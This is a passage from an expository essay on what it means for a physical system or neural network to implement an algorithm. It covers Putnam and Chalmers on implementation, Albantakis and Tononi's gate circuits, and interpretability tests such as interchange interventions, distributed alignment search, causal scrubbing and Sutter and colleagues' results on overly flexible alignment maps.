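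Using two clocks doesn't help. The first clock's four positions can be labelled 0, 0, 1, 1 for X, and the second's 0, 1, 1, 0 for Y. If the clocks start together, they reproduce the whole cycle. But if the first starts at position 3 and the second at position 1, the combination is 10, which should lead to 00, and the clocks go to 11 instead. Neither clock affects the other, so the labels fitted the cycle only because the clocks happened to be in step.

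Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, part of which first appeared in 1994, estimates how hard the definition is to satisfy. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten values for each has $10^{1000}$ possible states, and each state adds a constraint. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all the constraints is below one in $(10^{1000})^{10^{1000}}$. This estimate takes the labels as given, so it doesn't fully answer Putnam, who picks them to suit the object. The requirement that the parts vary independently limits that choice.

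### Objections that remain

Chalmers concedes that the definition still admits some false implementations. Suppose every part of a system records the previous states of all the parts, along with any input. Each part's state then reveals the whole history, so we can label it with whatever value the automaton requires, even after someone recombines the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation even in principle. Requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition might fix this, but Chalmers doesn't know how to state that requirement precisely.

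The definition may also be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable from place to place, so the variable has no region of its own. Sprevak (2012) argues in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the account isn't general enough, leaves some key relations unclear, and fails to block the triviality arguments. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories that escape Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with the weaker conclusion that the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several different complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and suggests that a mind would then belong to a system together with one of its automata, not to the system alone.

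In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects the appeal to what would have happened, replying that over a limited time every open system still reproduces the sequence of states in one run of an automaton. If experience depends only on what actually happens during the run, it is hard to see why unused transitions should matter to it. Whether or not this argument works for consciousness, it has much less force for causal structure, because an intervention often puts a system in a state it would not otherwise have reached.

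### Two circuits with one cycle

Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, study circuits of three logic gates, A, B and C. Each gate is 0 or 1, and all three update together, so a circuit has eight possible states. The researchers concentrate on the 5,040 circuits that run through all eight in a single cycle, one circuit for each order in which this can happen. Two of their examples follow these rules, where a prime marks a gate's next value and "maj" gives the value that at least two of its three inputs have:

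$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Circuit 1:}\quad & A' = \text{not } A\\
& B' = C \text{ if } A = 0 \text{ and } B = 1, \text{ otherwise not } C\\
& C' = B\\[4pt]
\text{Circuit 2:}\quad & A' = \text{maj}(\text{not } A,\ B,\ \text{not } C)\\
& B' = \text{maj}(A,\ B,\ \text{not } C)\\
& C' = \text{maj}(A,\ B,\ C)
\end{aligned}
$$

Starting with every gate at 0, they go through these states, with the gates in the order ABC:

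| Step | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 011 | 010 |
| 3 | 111 | 110 |
| 4 | 001 | 111 |
| 5 | 100 | 011 |
| 6 | 010 | 101 |
| 7 | 101 | 001 |
| 8 | 000 | 000 |

Matching the states row by row turns one circuit's state transitions into the other's, so the circuits are conjugate. In both circuits, the present state determines the next state and the previous one. If we labeled the eight rows "state 0" to "state 7" and removed the gate values, the two circuits would have the same table.

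The two circuits are wired differently, though. In circuit 1, gate A depends only on itself and gate C only on B, while in circuit 2 every gate depends on all three. Someone can work this out by watching one full cycle, because the circuit passes through every combination of values, but only if they can read the individual gates and not just the names of the whole states.

We can also tell the circuits apart by holding one gate fixed. With A held at 1 and the other gates starting at 0, circuit 1 cycles through four states (100, 110, 111, 101), while circuit 2 goes from 100 to 110 to 111 and stops there. Pairing the gates differently doesn't remove the difference, because holding any one gate of circuit 2 at either value never produces a cycle of more than two states. So the row-by-row matching doesn't translate "hold A at 1" in one circuit into holding any single gate in the other.

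The difference also matters when a circuit is part of a larger system. Albantakis and Tononi connect three gates to a fourth, which represents the environment and flips whenever the other three are all 1. Together the four gates run through all 16 of their states. If we replace the first three with another circuit that has the same table of whole states, but keep the environment's rule and connections, the combined system will usually behave differently. To restore the old sequence, we would have to change the environment too.

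A circuit and its time reversal also have equivalent cycles. Running the cycle backwards can require different gates and connections. More than half of the pairs that Albantakis and Tononi examined differed in at least one of their two measures of causal composition.

### What depends on integrated information theory

Those measures come from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Tononi originated. It holds that an experience corresponds to the way the parts of a system, alone and in combination, constrain one another's past and future. Albantakis and Tononi call this pattern the system's causal composition.

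The measure is based on how much information each group of gates provides about the next state when the other gates take random values. Suppose both circuits are in state 011. In circuit 1, A = 0 raises the chance that A will be 1 next from 50% to 100%, which provides 1 bit of information. C = 1 makes it 75% likely that B will be 0, which provides 0.19 bits. In circuit 2, A = 0 makes one value 75% likely for each of the three gates, which provides 0.57 bits in total. The measure counts only the information a group provides beyond the best prediction possible from its members when the group is split up.

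| Gates | Circuit 1 (bits) | Circuit 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.57 |
| B | 1 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.42 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.42 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.42 |
| All three | 1 | 0.83 |
| Total | 3.19 | 3.77 |

The same calculation for the previous state gives totals of 3.92 bits for circuit 1 and 6.66 for circuit 2. The second measure is how much of this information is lost by cutting the connections from one part of the circuit to the rest, using the cut that loses the least. It is 1.50 for circuit 2 and 0 for circuit 1, where B and C have no effect on A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing.

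The circuits have different wiring and respond differently when someone holds a gate fixed, whether or not the theory is correct, but the claim that these particular sums are the right way to measure the difference depends on the theory. Even those who accept the theory have some choice in how to measure it. Albantakis and Tononi replaced its usual measure of difference with a more standard one and left out several of its requirements. Drawing conclusions about experience from causal composition also requires the theory's assumptions about consciousness, and the gates provide no evidence for those.

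*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems that share an input–output function and a global cycle. It describes them as "equivalent in what they do extrinsically, but not in what they are intrinsically", and concludes that they would not have the same experience.

### The functionalist reply

A functionalist can answer that the wiring is a detail of construction, like the choice between copper and aluminium wires. On this view, the state transitions are what matter, and the two circuits have the same ones. Chalmers discusses a principle that would support this reply. It applies when a system implements a complicated automaton, the complicated automaton implements a simpler one, and either is enough to produce the system's behaviour. According to the principle, the system's cognitive properties then come from the simpler automaton, and the extra structure is irrelevant.

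This principle disregards too many differences between systems. An eight-position clock has the same table as the two circuits. Adding inputs and outputs rules out the clock, but by a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a single, simpler automaton. By the principle, any two systems that behave alike would then have the same mental properties, whatever goes on inside them, which is the behaviourism that functionalists meant to replace. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must give up either the principle or the use of automata whose states have no parts.

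Chalmers takes the second option and remains a functionalist. On that account, organisation is what matters for a mind, and it includes how the parts affect one another. When each gate is treated as one part, Circuits 1 and 2 implement different combinatorial-state automata. Chalmers could therefore agree with Albantakis and Tononi that the table of whole states leaves something out, without accepting their measures or their theory of experience.

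We still have to decide what counts as a part. Two circuits might match gate for gate while their gates contain different arrangements of transistors. Chalmers answers that a system implements many automata at different levels of detail. Whether it implements a particular automaton is an objective matter, but which automaton we ask about depends on what we want to explain.

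## A small XOR network: testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Albantakis and Tononi knew the rule for every gate in their circuits. Nobody chooses the rules in a trained neural network, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. They usually do this by treating the network as the detailed model and the algorithm as the simpler one in a causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) formalize this approach in *Causal Abstraction*.

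### One interchange intervention, step by step

A network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR, which is 1 only when its inputs $a$ and $b$ differ:

$$
h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2
$$

We count an output above 0.5 as 1. One algorithm for XOR computes whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND), then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. We hypothesize that $h_1$ represents OR, with 0 meaning no and 1 or 2 meaning yes, and that $h_2$ represents AND.

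| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neurons match the algorithm's variables on every input, but this doesn't show that they play the same part in producing the answer. An interchange intervention tests that:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 1). This gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and an output of 0.
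2. Run it on a source input, such as (0, 1), and record that $h_2 = 0$.
3. Run it on the base input again while holding $h_2$ at 0. The output is now 2, which counts as 1.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. On the base input, OR and AND are both 1. Replacing AND with its value on the source input, 0, changes the answer to 1.

The two answers agree, so this swap succeeds. It also puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, because on ordinary inputs $h_1$ is 2 only when $h_2$ is 1.

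Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. For an activation $h$ that supposedly represents a variable $V$,

$$
\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]
$$

where $b$ and $s$ range over the $n$ possible inputs. $N$ is the network's answer to the base input $b$ with $h$ taken from the source input $s$, $A$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. Our network has 16 pairs of inputs for each variable. All 32 swaps succeed, so the IIA is 100%.

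Another algorithm for XOR checks whether only $a$ is 1, checks whether only $b$ is 1, and answers 1 if either is true. It gives the same answers on every input. But if we align its two checks with $h_1$ and $h_2$, only 10 of the 16 swaps succeed for each, an IIA of 62.5%. This is weak support for the algorithm, since two unrelated sequences of fair coin tosses would agree half the time.

### Distributed alignment search

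A low IIA can also mean that we looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that computes AND. The network treats its two inputs as a point in a plane, rotates the point by 20 degrees to get $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. The proposed algorithm stores each input separately and then combines them.

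The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). If we copy $h_1$ from the source to the base, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false". The algorithm predicts "true", because both stored inputs are now 1. The swap fails because the rotation makes each neuron hold part of both inputs. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the output is 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts.

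Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It replaces the base activations $h_b$ with

$$
h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b)
$$

where $h_s$ is the list of source activations, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. This swaps the part of the activations that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

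Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks that compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, which is expected if the network had already combined the two checks. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the data that DAS learned from, so they may be somewhat too high.

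Even a perfect score can mislead about what an activation represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as "a man is in a taxi" and "a man is in a car". DAS found a place where the relation between the two differing words seemed to control the answer, with an IIA of 100%. But a further search split this place into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of 97% or 98%. The model was apparently storing the words, and swapping both of them also swaps their relation. The same search failed to split the result of the equality check into separate parts for the objects being compared.

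DAS can also find patterns in untrained networks, which have learned nothing. It raised the IIA above chance when the hidden layer was many times larger than the input, but not when the hidden layer was small. With non-linear translations, Sutter and colleagues exceeded 80% IIA on untrained networks. The next case is about this problem.

### Causal scrubbing

An earlier test, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), uses swaps that should make no difference. In our XOR network, if $h_1$ matters only because it represents OR, then replacing its value on (1, 1) with its value on (0, 1) should make no difference, because OR is 1 for both inputs. The swap changes the output from 0 to −1. The answer is still 0, but a score based on the exact output would show a small loss.

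Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every replacement of this kind that a hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the inputs. If the hypothesis assigns a meaning to an activation, the method replaces that activation with its value on a random input where it has the same meaning. If the activation doesn't matter under the hypothesis, the replacement comes from any random input. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

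Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested hypotheses about how a small network checks whether parentheses balance. The network kept about 84% to 88% of its performance when the hypothesis specified how some of the important components worked, and 72% when it specified all of them. For a network that continues repeated phrases, a simple hypothesis preserved only 35% of performance. A hypothesis that allowed information to take several more routes preserved 86%.

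Many researchers had instead set activations to zero to see whether they mattered. Redwood Research argued that this is the wrong test, since a network may depend on an activation having its usual size even if it carries no information about the current input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a clear example in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions.

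Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, such as shape and hue in the digit pictures from the first section. It can also accept a hypothesis that leaves out something important. Redwood Research gave up interpretability work a few months later, largely because its explanations scored so poorly. One of the researchers, Buck Shlegeris, later wrote that the field was unlikely to produce very faithful explanations of any non-toy model.

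### How Llama adds months

A study of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024, comes closer than Shlegeris expected, at least for one step of a simple task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that the model represents the months in a circle, so it might count six places round the circle. It might instead add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and convert 14 to February.

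Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to find where the model combines the month with the number. If the base question is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", swapping in only the source's month should make the model answer December. Such swaps succeeded almost every time just before a small feed-forward network in layer 18 processed the last word or symbol of the prompt. Immediately after that step, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and it became possible to swap the answer itself, with an IIA that reached 100%.

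Both algorithms would produce this result, since each has to combine the month and the number somewhere. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped activations between different tasks. With "6+8=" as the source and a question about months as the base, the model should answer February if it adds ordinary numbers. It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The equivalent swaps for weekdays and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time.

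The reverse swap is more informative. With "six months after August" as the source and an addition problem as the base, the model should answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting some answers that were too large by 100, such as 114. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers after the swap, which would not happen if the model counted round a circle of 12. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes seem to come from converting the sum to a month.

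The model does represent the sum itself on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 rather than every 12. A sum of 14, for example, is at position 4 on the circle that repeats every 10. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 step. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that step to zero reduced it only to 86%.

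They could also change the model's answers about months by turning the dials, using directions they had learned from addition alone. However, they had to make the signal ten times its usual strength, so other things besides these dials may help determine the answer. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

### Finding the inputs for which an algorithm holds

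An IIA between chance and 100% is hard to interpret, because an algorithm might be roughly right for every input or exactly right for only some. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by looking at individual pairs of inputs. They draw a graph with a point for each input that the network answers correctly, and link two inputs if swapping between them, in either direction, has the predicted effect. They then search for a large group, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the bucket.

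They tested this on a small language model trained to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where each of the three is true half the time. When they aligned the final answer with an early place in the network, the IIA was about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "$p$ and $q$" was always false, so the answer was the same as $r$, and one where "$p$ and $q$" was always true. This suggests that the early place holds only $r$, and a place that held only $r$ would score about 81%.

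Li and colleagues then added "$p$ and $q$" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found a place that held $p$. They thus recovered the whole algorithm, starting from the answer alone. They also ruled out "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)", which gives the same answers by different steps.

The method also worked on a model that was given ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last one, but not for those in between.

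A high score within a bucket doesn't always support the hypothesis. In the second bucket of the logic task, every answer is "true", so a swap can't produce a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also looked for where Llama-3.1-8B represents a city's language. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it rose to about 98% within buckets of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a swap that had no effect would pass too. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the alignment fails to represent language in general.

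### Counting the explanations of one network

All of these tests can reject an algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests reject all but one. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

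In one search, the researchers started with circuits. They tested every part of the network with everything else removed and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. In the other search, they started with algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. They tested only two algorithms by hand on this network, but tested all 56 suitable formulas for XOR on a second network of the same size.

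| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 100% | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to place them in the network | 159 | 12 |

There are so many interpretations partly because we can read one neuron in several ways. For example, one neuron in the second network has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when they differ, and its lowest when both are 1. A cut-off near 0 therefore tells us whether both inputs are 1, while a cut-off of 0.32 tells us whether both are 0.

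Other interpretations differ only in situations that no input produces. For example, two of them disagree only about what a later neuron does when it receives the signals for "both inputs are 1" and "both inputs are 0" at once. An interchange intervention could create this situation and might rule out one of them. Many of the 114,230 interpretations remain because the search checks them only on ordinary inputs, much as observation alone couldn't tell the classifiers of shape and hue apart.

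Searching with interventions leaves far fewer candidates, and the four successful formulas are similar because they all compute whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. They form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in whether they write an intermediate step as "yes" or "not no". The longer pair also has a redundant step, which combines the finished XOR with OR again. Whether these are four algorithms or one depends on which relabellings we allow, as it did for logistic growth.

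Disagreements about location are harder to explain away. In the second network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can represent "at least one input is 1". Swapping either one alone changes the answer as the formula predicts.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to place an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

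### Accept several explanations, or tighten the criteria?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations, as long as each is useful for predicting or controlling the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. Two explanations of a network, however, may agree only on the swaps that someone has tried, so they could give different predictions when someone tries to control the network in a new way.

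The other response is to set stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation. Preferring the simplest circuit helps only a little, because several may be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a different explanation. They see more promise in the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires a reason for anything an explanation leaves out.

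For example, two neurons can each represent "at least one input is 1", and assigning that meaning to one leaves out the other. Constructive abstraction lets a simpler model ignore leftover variables only if changing them doesn't affect the answer. Changing the omitted neuron does affect the answer, so this stricter definition rejects both choices. An explanation that passed would have to account for both neurons. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

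### Does the problem persist in large networks?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were as narrow as those in the XOR network, so the result is little evidence about how size affects the problem.

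Better evidence comes from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched it for circuits that could choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, and penalised any overlap with circuits already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each worked perfectly on its own, although they shared only 96 connections.

This shows that very different parts of the model can each do the task in isolation, but it doesn't show that they work independently when the whole model runs. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

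Yavuz found alternatives on a smaller scale by testing every subset of 12 neurons in three language models with between one and two billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character often changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 neurons' activations changed the answer this way, replacing those of either of two subsets with no neurons in common did too. This happened mostly when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. The study was small, and Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong preferences after seeing some of the results.

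However, different circuits may use the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each circuit copied a word from earlier in a sequence. The researchers used sequences of common words to find some circuits and sequences of rare words to find others. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search with the same kind of words. Yet circuits found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough on their own to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

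Interchange interventions gave the same result, because the researchers could swap internal activations between common and rare words. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In these networks, the method found circuits that differed in both their connections and their functions.

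## Equality and name-prediction tasks: when a flexible translation makes the test empty

One algorithm for XOR checks whether only $a$ is 1 and whether only $b$ is 1. It reached an IIA of just 62.5% on the small XOR network, but a defender of the algorithm could blame the alignment map, because distributed alignment search (DAS) tries only rotations and the definition of causal abstraction allows far more flexible maps. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Every interchange intervention then succeeds, including swaps of several variables at once, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works.

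### The five assumptions

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, and of digital images of a fixed size.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
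5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The small XOR network violates the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and we swap in the value of "only $a$ is 1". The answer should become 1 if the source is (1, 0) and stay at 0 if the source is (0, 1). But both sources produce the same activations, so no alignment map can make both swaps succeed.

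Larger networks usually lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption. The third assumption can fail because the last step of a language model may make some words impossible to produce, but this seems rare in practice.

### A map that works as a lookup table

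Suppose an XOR network gives different activations for all four inputs. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let the alignment map translate the activations for input $k$ into the pair $(k, k)$. The first number stands for the variable "only $a$ is 1", and the second is spare. Either number identifies the input, so the first alone determines the variable's value.

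If we take the first number from a source input and keep the second from the base, we get a mixed pair such as (3, 1). No input produces a mixed pair, so we are free to decide which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm predicts:

| Base | Source | Mixed pair | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 1 |
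| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 0 |

There are 12 mixed pairs. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. A small enough change to them doesn't change the answer, so there are infinitely many. We can therefore use different activations for each pair, which keeps the map reversible, and every swap succeeds.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It also works for an infinite list of inputs, since there are enough real numbers to give each input its own label. The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to tell its inputs apart and be able to produce each answer. As with the labels on Putnam's rock, the structure comes from whoever chose the translation.

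This kind of map can give completely different translations to two almost identical sets of activations, whereas the relabelling in a conjugacy has to be continuous. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs.

The proof needs the fifth assumption only for cases in which a swap changes nothing, such as replacing an input's activations with its own. The map can't correct the network's answer in these cases, because translating the activations and then translating them back doesn't change them. But with $n$ inputs, only $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs in the formula for IIA match an input with itself, so a network that can't do the task might still get a nearly perfect score.

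### Comparing pairs of objects

To test whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues used the equality task from the original DAS work, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They tried three kinds of alignment map. With the identity map, they used the neurons as they are and searched for the best ones to swap. The linear map, the kind DAS normally uses, rotates or reflects the activations. The non-linear map is a neural network whose computation can run backwards.

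With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that checks both pairs was again much lower in the third layer than in the first two, as if the network had combined the two checks by then. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave this evidence about where the network combines the checks. The same happened with an algorithm that checks only the left pair as a separate step.

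The non-linear map also scored above 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, in the best of five attempts. As the networks trained, simpler maps began to score well too.

A third algorithm stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect one should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs and found no two the same, so the network had apparently not lost the information. The map could memorise 1,000 training examples, reaching an IIA above 99% on them, but its IIA on a training set of 1.28 million was no more than 55%.

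The network makes this table hard to learn by pushing together inputs that agree on both equality checks. Among the original inputs, the closest two that agreed on both checks were about half as far apart as the closest two that differed on at least one. By the third layer, they were about 45 times closer. A map must magnify these tiny differences to recover the first object, but not to recover only the equality checks.

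### Predicting the right name

The second task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, but only the two largest had learned the task.

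With an eight-layer non-linear map, all four models reached an IIA of 100% while their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they break its fifth assumption. The swaps can still succeed, though, because the map determines the answer whenever the base and source differ. After training, the two smallest models scored lower than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their activations had become too similar late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to use.

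The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly both before and after that point, so its score did not show whether the model had learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

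Training therefore affected how complicated a successful map had to be, but not whether one existed. This suggests that a simple map is better evidence than a complicated one, though it doesn't establish how simple the map needs to be.

### Four ways to limit the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. They gave sensible results on both tasks, and Sutter and colleagues recommend them when there is good reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly. But researchers often want to find out how the network stores information. Growing evidence suggests that some networks store some information non-linearly, so a low score with a linear map could mean either that the proposed algorithm is wrong or that the network stores its variables non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy at predicting names, which suggests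 that they too can partly learn the task.

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to detect information in a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to calculate the information on its own. Some researchers limited how much a probe could memorise, while others measured its complexity alongside its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues write that the argument was never resolved, and they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

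A more practical control is to test the same kind of map on a network with random weights. The eight-layer map fails this control because it scores 100% on untrained models. If a map scores much higher on the trained network, training must have changed something that affects the results of the swaps, but it need not have produced the proposed algorithm.

Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs, where a lookup table would fail. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another with no names in common, the IIA was low. This is good evidence that the map had learned something about particular names rather than how the model orders them. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and on new objects in the equality task, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. Sutter and colleagues don't know why the maps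 generalise as far as they do.

### Parasite features

The same problem can arise with a linear map that works on new inputs. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter and colleagues develop their thought experiment about a neuron that encodes a subject's gender but has no effect. Such an illusion needs only one direction in the activations that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, because the map links the two even if the network never does.

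Suppose the first of two activations is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second determines the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above 0. Every subject is singular, so the second activation is always −1. When we swap one coordinate of a linear map, the new activations are

$$
h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w
$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The direction $r$ is the one along which we compare the two inputs, $w$ is the one in which we move the base, and $r \cdot w = 1$. If $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, swapping a woman into a sentence about a man gives

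$$
(-1, -1) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (1, 1)
$$

The second activation is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (−1, −3), and the verb is singular. The subject's gender appears to control the verb.

If the difference between men and women were only a tenth as large, $w = (1, 10)$ would make up for it. A rotation is less flexible because $r$ and $w$ must be the same unit vector. With the numbers above, a rotation could at best bring the second activation to exactly 0. But if men were at −2 and women at 2, comparing and moving along the diagonal would take (−2, −1) to (0, 1), which is plural.

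Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can arise with both general linear maps and rotations, though rotations require stronger conditions. For general linear maps, the distance between the two groups must be large relative to the variation within each group, because a map that magnifies the distance also magnifies the variation.

Their proof also assumes, without saying so, that the model already follows the algorithm when nobody intervenes. It doesn't in the gender example, where swapping one woman for another leaves the verb singular, but an algorithm in which women take plural verbs requires a plural. The experiment on gender requires only that such swaps change nothing, so it is weaker than a full test of abstraction. The experiment on addition doesn't have this weakness, because the model can add.

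### Gender, carrying and sentiment

The experiments used a map that rotates all the activations and then stretches them within a single plane, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On the gender task, this map worked better than a rotation in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap using this map made the intended form of the verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two did equally well, at about 12 times.

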